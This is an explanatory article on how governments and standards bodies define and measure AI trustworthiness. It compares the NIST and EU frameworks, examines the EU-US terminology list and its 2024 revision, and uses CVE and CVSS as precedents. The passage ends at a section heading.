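# Shared vocabulary and measurable metrics for AI trustworthiness

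## What do trustworthiness, risk and measurement mean, and who defines them for AI?

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of properties, in the system and in the people who build and run it, that would justify relying on it. Typical examples are safety, accuracy, fairness and openness to inspection. Since the late 2010s, governments, standards bodies and researchers have listed such properties, defined them, and developed methods for expressing each one as a number or a grade. This work matters most to people who must judge a system they did not build, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software or a regulator examining a program that ranks job applicants.

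The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, defines an AI system broadly in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. NIST's own documents now call these systems "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename AI. Federal pages have used "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" since September 2026. Dinner (2026) draws on internal documents and recordings to describe the order's effects at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new name does not indicate how capable a system is.

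Risk is, loosely, the chance of a harm combined with its severity, though official definitions differ. A system that lacks one of the listed properties of trustworthiness is more likely to do harm, or likely to do more of it.

### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other. A con artist's victim trusts someone who doesn't deserve it, while a household that boils perfectly safe tap water distrusts a trustworthy supplier. Both examples appear in the philosopher Onora O'Neill's BBC lectures on public trust, excerpted as O'Neill (2002), *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. She also warned that what people say about trust can differ from what they do. People who tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants still want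 their operations, and complain when the operations are late. Neither their answers nor their behaviour shows whether the consultants are any good.

People usually trust someone to do a particular thing. A patient may trust a doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. The trusted party has to be competent at the task and willing to do it. Most philosophers also hold that trust is more than reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock can be disappointed when it breaks but hardly betrayed. In AI policy, "trust" usually means only a person's attitude of relying on a system. Willingness still matters, but it makes more sense to expect it of the company that sells the software than of the software itself. This is a reason to count the conduct of developers and operators as part of trustworthiness.

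The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is trustworthy, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Good evidence, including a test result, can be misleading. A buyer who relies on a careful test has justified trust in the system even if the system later fails.

Researchers do not always distinguish trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that some treated trustworthiness as an objective attribute of a system and others as a user's perception of it. Their methods differed in the same way. Some teams used questionnaires or counted how often participants agreed with the machine, while others computed technical scores such as precision, the share of a system's positive findings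 that are correct. Agreement describes users, and it would be high for a persuasive system that was often wrong. The review called this mixture of definitions and methods a "problematic conflation". It also found that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit check that the property was present. The sample comes from two conferences, so it is weak evidence about engineering practice elsewhere.

### The European components and the American characteristics

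Two lists recur in later documents. The older one is European. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented its guidelines after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The Cambridge research centre CSER, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member, counted 52 experts in the group, from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. On the summary page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has three components:

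- It is lawful: it respects all applicable laws and regulations.
- It is ethical: it respects ethical principles and values.
- It is robust, in a technical sense and with regard to its social environment.

Each component is necessary but not sufficient on its own, according to The IT Law Wiki's overview of the guidelines. A program for sorting benefit claims could comply with every statute and still break down whenever a form has an unusual layout. The experts then set out seven requirements: human oversight of the system, with people still able to make their own informed decisions; safety and technical robustness; privacy and sound data management; transparency; fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination; benefit to society and the environment; and accountability for what the system does. In July 2020, after a pilot with outside organisations, they issued ALTAI, a checklist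 that developers and users of AI can use to assess themselves against these requirements.

The American list comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 under a mandate from Congress. The list also has seven entries, which NIST calls characteristics. The meanings below condense the explanations in the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

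| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing as required |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades safely |
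| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, without which nobody can be held to account |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a decision, and why, in terms of the system's purpose |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information |
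| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination, whether they arise in institutions, in data and computation, or in human thinking |

NIST defined some terms more exactly than others. It quoted international standards to define validity, reliability and safety. It did the same for accuracy (how close results come to true values) and robustness (whether a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances), which it places under "valid and reliable". It gave no such definition for fairness, and wrote that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ among cultures and applications.

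NIST's diagram gives the seven characteristics different roles, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the others and "accountable and transparent" alongside all of them. Improving one characteristic can also weaken another. Techniques that protect privacy may lower accuracy when data are sparse, and an interpretable model may predict less accurately than one that people cannot interpret. NIST noted that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, because the resolution depends on the values at stake. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement.

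The two sets of seven overlap heavily but are not identical. Only the European set has separate headings for human oversight and environmental well-being, and the American set does not list lawfulness as a characteristic. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Existing documents still build on the 2023 list.

### Vocabulary, taxonomy, crosswalk and standard

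Four kinds of document do different jobs, and a restaurant kitchen shows the difference more easily than software does.

A vocabulary is a list of terms with agreed definitions. In food safety, it would define "cross-contamination" as the transfer of harmful microbes or substances from one food or surface to another. A taxonomy sorts terms into classes and subclasses. For example, food hazards are biological, chemical or physical, and the biological ones include bacteria, viruses and parasites. Inspectors who share a taxonomy can agree on where a new problem belongs and notice which classes they have not yet checked.

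A crosswalk is a table that maps the terms or requirements of one document onto those of another. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's model Food Code calls for kitchens to hold perishable food at 5 °C or below, while the general limit in English law is 8 °C. A crosswalk would put these two rules in the same row, so a restaurant chain could see that they correspond. They are not equivalent, though, because a fridge at 7 °C would meet the English limit but not the Food Code's.

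A technical standard sets out agreed requirements or methods, often in a form that lets someone check compliance. An example of such a requirement is "Keep the fridge at or below 5 °C and record the temperature twice a day." A compliance check by an inspector or certification firm is called a conformity assessment.

Vocabularies, taxonomies, standards and crosswalks all exist for AI. *International Standards on AI*, compiled by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in October 2026, lists a core international standard that defines foundational terms such as bias and robustness. It also lists ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, and a standard with requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The labels can be confusing because standards bodies also publish vocabularies and taxonomies as "standards". A single document can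 also contain more than one kind. In November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems, that includes both a taxonomy and a glossary of key terms. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software architects, records crosswalks from the NIST framework to the OECD's AI principles, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

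### Process metrics and outcome metrics

A metric is a defined rule for turning observations into a number or grade. An inspector measuring the hygiene of the same kitchen could count the days last month on which staff recorded the fridge temperature, or calculate the share of cooks who hold a hygiene certificate. These are process metrics, which measure what the organisation did. She could instead swab the chopping boards and count bacteria, or find out how many diners fell ill per 10,000 meals. These are outcome metrics, which measure how the kitchen performs or what effects it has.

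Process metrics, such as a restaurant's temperature readings, are easy to collect and available before anyone eats, but a cook can make up a month of readings in one evening. Outcome metrics, such as illness among diners, are much closer to what a restaurant inspector cares about. However, illness is rare, may appear days later, and may have been caused by a meal somewhere else. For AI, the share of identified risks that have a named owner is a process metric, and the rate at which a diagnostic system misses tumours is an outcome metric.

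Outcome metrics can be manipulated too. O'Neill observed that British public services were judged by indicators "chosen for ease of measurement and control" rather than for how accurately they captured quality. Exam passes are an outcome, yet a school can raise them by switching to an easier exam board. The general difficulty is that nobody can directly observe qualities such as good teaching, hygiene or fairness. Researchers call such a quality a construct and infer it from indicators. A metric's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the construct.

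### The bodies that write the definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop their AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint technical committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies. Its standards include ISO/IEC 22989, the core AI vocabulary, and ISO/IEC 42001.

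CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) handles AI and drafts the standards that the European Commission has requested to support the EU's AI Act.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes technical standards. Its 7000 series covers ethical questions in system design, including the transparency of autonomous systems.

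The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI set out principles that governments can commit to. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the Recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989.

NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has evaluated automated recognition systems since the late 1960s, beginning with fingerprints. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, most of this work has measured accuracy and robustness, while measures of bias, interpretability and transparency are still under investigation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. The Secretary of Commerce created it in June 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute. The center evaluates AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or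 chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, and assists industry with voluntary standards. Its current name is in the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

All these bodies write texts that organisations are free to ignore. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use", and the OECD's recommendation does not bind the governments that adhere to it. EU law does, however, give JTC 21's work a route to legal effect. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard that the Commission requested, it counts as a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The company may still prove compliance in some other way. Texts from ISO, IEEE, NIST or the OECD gain force only when a legislature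 copies a definition into a statute, a government buyer writes a standard into a contract, or CEN and CENELEC adopt an ISO text as a European standard. The Food Code works like this in the United States, where the federal agency publishes a model that becomes law in the states that adopt it.

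## Why do governments and standards bodies want a common vocabulary for AI risk?

Each of these bodies keeps its own list of definitions, even where it borrows from the others. A company that sells one AI product in Boston and Berlin may therefore have to describe the same risk in two sets of terms. American and European officials took up this problem in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum launched in 2021 to coordinate trade and technology policy. Their plan of work is the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), or Joint Roadmap for short. Its reasoning runs in three steps:

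1. Shared terms let people on both sides communicate about a risk and about how to treat it.
2. People who mean the same thing by "robustness" can design tests of it whose results are comparable.
3. Comparable results make risk assessments interoperable, so a regulator or buyer on one side of the Atlantic can make use of an assessment from the other.

Each step makes the next one possible but does not guarantee it. Two laboratories can agree on what accuracy means and still produce figures that aren't comparable, because one tested a skin-cancer program on dermatology patients and the other on the general public. The Council acknowledged that the context of use matters, and that accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge whether a system is acceptable to deploy. Nobody is obliged to accept a test report just because they can understand it. Officials who presented the plan to outside groups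 said that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the Council would not produce standards, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI*.

The plan had three strands of work, each with its own group of experts:

- Terminology: the experts would map the terms in the main American and European documents and in international standards, then develop a shared understanding of words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness". They went on to publish a joint list of terms.
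- Standards and tools: both sides would cooperate in international standards bodies and survey the existing tools for checking AI systems. They also promised a shared repository of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness, which anyone could consult online. In the short term they planned only to settle how to choose its contents.
- Monitoring: a tracker would record existing and emerging risks, using data on incidents, and joint work on tests would cover characteristics of trustworthiness as well as accuracy.

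### How common terms save work

A standards committee that needs to define "robustness" can cite an existing international definition instead of negotiating a new one, as NIST did in its 2023 framework. People who read both documents then need to learn only one definition.

Common terms can also spare people from repeating tests. Suppose an American laboratory reports that a program for reading chest X-rays is robust. A hospital in Lyon can use the report if it and the laboratory both take "robust" to mean steady performance on blurred or badly exposed images. If the hospital takes it to mean resistance to deliberate tampering, someone has to run new tests. The Council noted that evaluations can serve as compliance tests. It also committed both sides to the World Trade Organization's principles on technical barriers to trade, including basing technical rules and conformity assessments on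 international standards where appropriate. Without such a commitment, a government can keep foreign products out by requiring its own test.

Serious failures of any one AI system may be too rare for a single country to see a pattern. Pooling reports helps, but only if the contributors count the same events. If one country records every wrong diagnosis and another records only those that injured a patient, the first country's systems will look more dangerous even if both countries' systems perform equally well.

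Public buyers could gain too. A city that wants parking-enforcement software could copy a clause from another city's tender, and bidders could answer both tenders with one set of documents, as long as both use "error rate" to mean the same thing. All these savings are plausible, but the Council did not quantify them.

### Interoperable and harmonised terms

Harmonised terms have a single definition that everyone uses. Interoperable terms may have different definitions, provided that people can translate one into the other without losing anything that matters. (The EU's "harmonised standards" are a separate legal category.)

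Road-death statistics show the difference between interoperable and harmonised definitions. Until 2005, France counted only victims who died within six days of a crash, while many other countries counted deaths within thirty. Statisticians could make the totals comparable by raising the French figure by a few per cent, so the definitions were interoperable for that purpose. But the adjustment didn't help anyone decide whether to count a particular victim who died on the tenth day. France then harmonised its definition with theirs by adopting the thirty-day rule.

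A translation that is good enough for one use may fail in another. For example, a rough match between two meanings of "risk" may be enough for a researcher comparing national policies, but not for a manufacturer who needs to know whether a law applies.

Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, interprets the roadmap as an attempt to make policies interoperable through shared terms, without harmonising regulation. The U.S. and EU disagreed over who should be responsible for assessing risk and how much should be voluntary, and they left those differences in place. The Council's wording was less consistent than Omaar's reading suggests, because it used both "interoperable definitions" and "uniformity of risk measurements", and uniform measurement requires something close to a single definition.

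### A precedent in cybersecurity: common names for flaws

Computer security had a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1998, a dozen leading organisations each had a different name for one well-known flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers. Cisco called it "HTTP-cgi-phf", while the mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Martin, Christey and Baker listed the names in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*.

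The flaws had so many names that nobody could count them. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes this problem at MITRE, a non-profit company that gives the US government technical support. Mann and Christey looked up flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanning tool had 13 checks, which referred to 6 official advisories, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. They could not tell how many flaws there were. Buyers of security software had the same trouble. In a case from Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), a tool with 400 advertised checks covered about as many distinct problems as one with 200.

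Mann and Christey proposed a public list that would give each flaw only a unique name and a short description. They left out the type of flaw and even the affected operating system, because every extra field would give people more to disagree about. Companies could keep their own databases and link each entry to the common name. MITRE formed a board of 12 companies and research organisations to agree on the entries. The list, now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened in September 1999 with 321 entries.

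Software vulnerabilities are much easier to count now. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. The figures differ by less than 3% because both trackers count entries in the same list.

The common names also let people compare lists that different organisations keep. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, maintains a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos found published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the catalogue had risen only 37%. AI tools were finding flaws in old code faster than attackers were using them. The first figure alone would have overstated the growth in danger.

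### The same precedent: severity scores

Agreeing on how serious a flaw is has proved harder. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether a victim has to do something first, and how far an attack would expose confidential data. A formula converts the answers into a score, which falls into one of five levels from "none" to "critical". Severity, like trustworthiness, is an abstract quality, so research on CVSS shows how consistently people apply a shared definition of such a quality.

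Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. Each rated four flaws from written descriptions. They agreed least on a question about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page that runs whenever someone visits. The question was whether visiting the page counts as an action by the victim. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, answers yes in its published examples, but only 58% of the raters did. The coefficient of agreement was 0.02, where 1 is full agreement and the researchers classed anything up to 0.2 as very poor.

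Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity level. Depending on the flaw, between a third and just over half of the raters changed their assessment. Measurement reliability, or how consistently repeated measurements give the same result, was therefore poor even for a single rater. People with more years of CVSS experience did not rate flaws any better. About 30% of participants had never read the official documentation, and those who consulted it while rating did better. The researchers deliberately chose flaws and questions that experts found difficult, so their figures probably overstate the disagreement over a typical flaw. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

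Published scores vary as well. Hundreds of organisations can issue CVE entries, and many add their own CVSS ratings. For years, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) independently rated the same flaws. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the two ratings for 44,180 flaws. For 194 of 266 issuers (73%), the ratings of the median flaw differed on at least one of the eight CVSS questions. Some issuers' own ratings were also inconsistent. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of 159 groups of flaws that had the same description, type of weakness and affected product.

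These differences cause problems for anyone who pools the data. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a program that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions and tested it on ratings from different issuers. Its accuracy on the question about the victim's actions fell by about 40% when they used ratings from the security firm Wordfence. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because certain versions of Linux turn on protections by default that others leave off, which makes the same flaw less severe on those versions. Other differences came from thin descriptions, information that only the issuer had, and ambiguities in CVSS itself.

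The researchers also reported an improvement on a second measure. The share of issuers whose median flaw differed from the NVD's rating fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% afterwards. However, this measure counts flaws that the NVD has not rated as agreement, and NIST had been falling behind since early 2024, so part of the improvement may only reflect missing NVD ratings. These ratings will become rarer still because NIST stopped routinely rating flaws that the issuer had already rated in April 2026, after submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST 2026).

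Even the simple records of names and descriptions need continuing work. In September 2026, CISA proposed ways to measure their quality, such as how often a record needs correction after publication, but set no targets (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Most CVE entries describe a specific flaw in particular software, which other researchers can often reproduce and the vendor can usually remove with a patch. Trustworthiness characteristics, by contrast, are qualities that a system has to some degree and in some setting. A list of flaws could not usefully record that a recruitment program "is unfair", because whether it is unfair depends on the applicants, the job and the definition of fairness.

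CVE had trouble with problems that depend on their setting. In 2000 MITRE received about 8,400 older records from other organisations' databases and set 1,100 aside for further study. Many of these described insecure configurations, which vary from system to system and can be described at several levels of detail, as Martin and colleagues explained. Many AI failures are more like a bad configuration than the bug in phf.

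The Joint Roadmap's tracker for AI incidents could borrow more from CVE than the definitions of trustworthiness could. A crash involving a self-driving car, for example, has a date and a place, so a common identifier could stop two databases from counting it twice.

CVSS is the closer parallel for those definitions, and it is discouraging because its users had a detailed specification and still disagreed. Some metrics may produce less disagreement. CVSS raters typically spend five minutes working from a short description, whereas a computer can calculate an error rate from stored test results and get the same answer every time. However, people still have to choose the test cases and decide what counts as an error.

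### Objections to a common vocabulary

Researchers do not yet agree on how to define or test many of these qualities, and an official definition could entrench a poor understanding of them. The Council recognised part of this danger when it warned that standards without a valid technical basis may hamper innovation. Mann and Christey answered a similar worry about CVE from the history of science. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. The list was incomplete and chemists had not agreed on how to classify the elements, but it helped them share findings. Zoologists once treated the Kodiak bear and the grizzly as separate species and later merged them. On this view, a provisional vocabulary helps a science mature, provided that people revise it.

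This reply is stronger for names than for definitions. Lavoisier chose the name "oxygen", meaning "acid-former", because of a theory that proved wrong, and chemists kept the name without harm. A mistaken definition of robustness could do more damage, because engineers would design their tests around it.

Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about values. Csernatoni (2023), in *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*, called "trustworthy" AI a "buzzworthy" term. She observed that the Joint Roadmap focused on technical matters and did not prohibit worrying uses such as facial recognition in public spaces. In her view, the EU and the United States governed AI differently partly because they ranked values differently. Two governments could define accuracy the same way and still disagree about whether the police should scan faces in a crowd.

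Csernatoni nevertheless wanted common definitions as a first step, with good reason. Once both sides measure false matches in the same way, they can argue openly about how many to tolerate, or whether any number is low enough to justify the practice. That works for a narrow term such as "false match rate", but negotiators can agree on "trustworthy" or "fair" by keeping the definition vague, which hides their disagreement.

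A common vocabulary reduces the number of crosswalks needed to link many existing vocabularies. Mann and Christey calculated how much work pairwise linking would take for databases of flaws. Linking every pair among *n* vocabularies takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, because each vocabulary has *n* − 1 partners and each pair needs only one crosswalk. Linking each one to a common vocabulary takes only *n*. For ten vocabularies, that means 10 crosswalks instead of 45. For two, it means 2 instead of 1, so the United States and the EU on their own would do better with a direct crosswalk. Mapping each other's terms was an early task in their plan. The case for a common vocabulary becomes stronger as more countries and standards bodies take part.

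The saving comes with a loss of precision. Mann and Christey distinguished entries that are equal, entries where one includes the other, and entries that merely overlap. If A includes B and B includes C, then A includes C, but the same does not hold for overlap. Suppose one country's term covers attacks and accidents, the common term covers accidents and misuse, and another country's term covers misuse and design errors. Both national terms overlap with the common term but not with each other. A crosswalk through the common vocabulary has to record the type of match, or its users will assume an equivalence that does not exist.

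Shared terms may also favour those who write them. A company whose tests already fit the official definition of robustness can keep them, while its competitors must pay for new ones. Omaar repeated a complaint that European standards bodies had excluded experts from foreign firms who had contributed constructively for years. American officials also had commercial interests at stake. They objected that the EU's planned duties for providers of general-purpose AI could be very burdensome, and Csernatoni pointed out that the leading providers were large American companies.

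People usually reply that fair procedures can limit this advantage. Mann and Christey expected that CVE might need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts of interest between participants. MITRE took on that role, and board members from rival companies reviewed and voted on proposed entries. The Council likewise promised open and impartial procedures, with support for small firms and a place for affected communities. But a company has far more to gain from influencing how fairness is defined than how a bug is named, and a small charity with a seat on the committee may not have the staff to attend its meetings.

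## How was the EU-US list of AI terms made, and what did it leave undefined?

Experts working on the Joint Roadmap's terminology strand published the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* in May 2023. It defines 65 terms, and its first edition shows each side's wording next to the text the experts chose, so readers can see how the two governments settled on each definition.

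### How the experts chose and merged definitions

The experts chose terms that were essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI, in which more dangerous uses face stricter rules. Each term's definition also had to help the EU and the United States cooperate. The experts then collected existing definitions from official documents, standards and academic work, and looked for the closest match between the two sides. Most entries have a European definition, an American definition and a final one, each with its source.

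The labels "EU" and "US" describe the definitions' origins only loosely, and a "US" definition was often just one that the American experts had picked. Many of the EU definitions come from ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist from 2020, or from a glossary by the European Commission's research centre. The US definitions come from NIST, but also from a think tank's glossary, the documentation of a software toolkit and, for "profiling", the EU's data protection regulation.

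The European and American texts were easy to merge when they described the same thing. Both defined data poisoning as an attack in which someone tampers with the data a system learns from, and the final entry combines their wording. But for "adversarial machine learning", the European text defined a deceptive input, such as a doctored image, while the American text defined a field of research. The experts first joined the two definitions, so the entry began by describing a field of research and ended by describing an input. When they revised the list, they kept only the field of research.

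Of the 65 terms, 27 have a definition from only one side, so there was nothing to merge. The American side supplied 22 of these and the European side 5. The imbalance is greatest among the terms about measurement, where only "accuracy" has a definition from each side. The other five are "test", "evaluation", "verification", "validation" and TEVV, the US government's umbrella term for all four activities. Their wording comes entirely from an American commission on AI and national security. These definitions may be good, but the published table has no European alternatives to compare them with.

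The list is only loosely a "taxonomy", as its title calls it. The experts sorted the terms into five clusters (AI lifecycle, measurement, technical system attributes, governance, and "trustworthy") with no subclasses. "Chatbot" is in the "trustworthy" cluster alongside "safety", and "classifier" is in a different cluster from "classification".

The experts wrote that they did not aim at "complete harmonisation", since differences in law and culture may require different definitions. The side-by-side columns suit this interoperable approach because a reader can see what would change between EU and US usage. The final column suits harmonisation better because it offers one text, with no guidance on translating it back into either side's usage.

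### The 2024 revision

The European Commission and NIST invited outside experts to comment on the list in October and November 2023. They received 34 contributions, which addressed 41 of the 65 terms. The experts considered changes to 27 of those terms and amended 24. They also added 13 new ones, including "prompt" and "confabulation", the invention of plausible falsehoods by generative AI. The revised list appeared in April 2024 as the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

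Six named experts prepared the list, three from NIST and three from the European side. One of them, Gry Hasselbalch, wrote a book that is among the sources for the entry on "human-centric AI".

Several entries improved in the revised edition. The first edition divided large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into "generative" and "discriminatory" types. The usual technical term for a model that sorts inputs into classes is "discriminative", and the error was awkward because the document also defines discrimination. The revised entry drops the division.

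The entry on accuracy became shorter and less useful for measurement. The 2023 version included an informal rule that accuracy is the fraction of predictions a model gets right, along with a warning that the appropriate metric depends on the task. The 2024 version keeps only a general statement about closeness to true values. A hospital can calculate the fraction of correct diagnoses from a test, but it would have to decide what "closeness" means for a diagnosis before it could calculate it.

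The second edition also dropped the European and American columns, so readers can no longer see where the two sides differed. Because it covers only new and amended terms, anyone who wants the whole vocabulary needs both documents. An annex lists "deep learning" as amended, but the new edition has no entry for it.

### Reliability, traceability, robustness and bias

Four entries from the first edition show what merging could do to a definition. The table condenses the wording.

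| Term | European text | American text | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs that were not part of its training or earlier tests | A first estimate is close to later estimates | The European text |
| Traceability | Someone can follow a piece of data through sampling, labelling, processing and decision | Someone can trace an item's history from records; or a measurement result is linked to a reference standard by an unbroken chain of comparisons | The European text |
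| Robustness | The system is technically robust, and also robust "from a social perspective" | The system maintains its performance in varied circumstances | Both texts combined |
| AI bias | Systematic, repeatable errors create unfair outcomes | A systematic error; where fairness is at stake, one that favours privileged groups | Both texts combined, under the name "harmful AI bias" |

The two texts on **reliability** describe different qualities. Suppose a program estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray. It is reliable in the American sense if it gives almost the same age every time it processes the same film, even if that age is always four years too high. Reliability in the European sense requires it to behave as expected on films unlike any it has processed before. The American text came from the OECD and fits official statistics, where a first estimate of economic growth is often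 revised later.

The European sense was a sensible choice for AI, but it is hard to test because testers can only try a sample of new inputs and hope that later inputs resemble the sample. The choice also left the list without a word for consistent measurement, the quality that the CVSS severity ratings lacked.

The list's entry for "Trustworthy AI" uses the phrase "valid and reliable" from NIST's framework, but neither column uses NIST's definition of reliability, which is that a system keeps performing as required. A reader who looks up "reliability" to understand the phrase will find a different definition from NIST's.

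The experts dropped a sense of **traceability** that matters for comparing measurements. In that sense, a grocer's scale is traceable if someone has checked it against a weight that a laboratory compared with a better weight, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison has a stated uncertainty, so two grocers' scales can be compared even if nobody has put them side by side. The sense they kept is about tracking the path of data, which would help an investigator find out which hospital supplied a mislabelled X-ray.

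Both senses are useful, and the experts had reason to prefer the one about data, because AI has few reference standards to trace a result back to. But the Joint Roadmap was a plan for making measurements comparable, and no other entry in the list covers whether two laboratories measured against the same reference.

The final definition of **robustness** has a technical half and a social half, and people can test only the technical half. For example, a tester can measure a program's error rate on clear photographs, then on blurred ones, and report the difference. The tester has to choose the kinds of blur and decide how large an increase in errors is acceptable, but the procedure is clear. The social half requires that the system "duly takes into account the context and environment in which [it] operates". The entry does not specify how to recognise this or who decides what is due.

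A reviewer could assess the social half of robustness by, for instance, interviewing the nurses who use a diagnostic program. That might be more informative than the blur test. But because "robustness" now covers both halves, a vendor can publish the blur test result under that heading, and a buyer who knows the joint definition may assume that someone has examined the nurses' work too.

The entry on AI bias changed most between the editions. In the first, the entry for "AI (or algorithmic) bias" defined *harmful* AI bias, and a separate entry for "harmful bias" was mainly about people's conscious and unconscious prejudices. The second edition defines bias as a system treating groups differently, and harmful bias as bias that has negative impacts, such as unfair outcomes.

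This separation is useful because people can measure a difference between groups before arguing about whether it is harmful. For example, a program that sends most of its breast-screening reminders to women treats the sexes differently but harms nobody. However, the new entry drops the older statistical sense of bias, so a statistician and a lawyer could still misunderstand each other. A program that overestimates everyone's age by five years makes a systematic error, but under the new entry it is not biased, because it treats all groups alike.

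The second edition did not apply the distinction to "discrimination", which it defines as differential treatment of individuals based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion. Read literally, this definition covers a hospital offering kosher meals to Jewish patients. Yet the entry for harmful bias gives discriminatory outcomes as an example of a negative impact.

### Is the definition of "Trustworthy AI" an agreement?

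The experts defined "trustworthy AI", the list's central term, by placing the EU and US definitions one after the other. The entry begins with the three European components, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and then lists NIST's seven characteristics almost word for word. It then extends trustworthiness to the people and processes involved in a system's life cycle, and the second edition adds a sentence about human rights and democratic values.

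The entry does not explain how the two lists relate. If a system has to satisfy both, the joint definition is stricter than either side's own. If the seven characteristics only spell out what "ethical" and "robust" mean, the joint definition is roughly the European one with more detail. Robustness makes the relationship even less clear, because it is one of three main components in the European list, while NIST treats it as part of being "valid and reliable".

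A recruitment program that scores well on all seven of NIST's characteristics, but whose owner has ignored a legal duty to register it, would fail the European list. It could still pass NIST's, which leaves out lawfulness. The joint entry seems to follow the European list, but only if "has three components" is meant as a requirement.

The experts on each side accepted the other's definition as a legitimate description of trustworthy AI, and neither side had to give anything up. This has diplomatic value, and it may be all that was possible while both governments were building policies on their own lists. But it didn't give them a shared meaning that would lead two assessors to the same verdict on the same system. A crosswalk between the three components and the seven characteristics would have brought them closer to that.

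### The 41 pending terms

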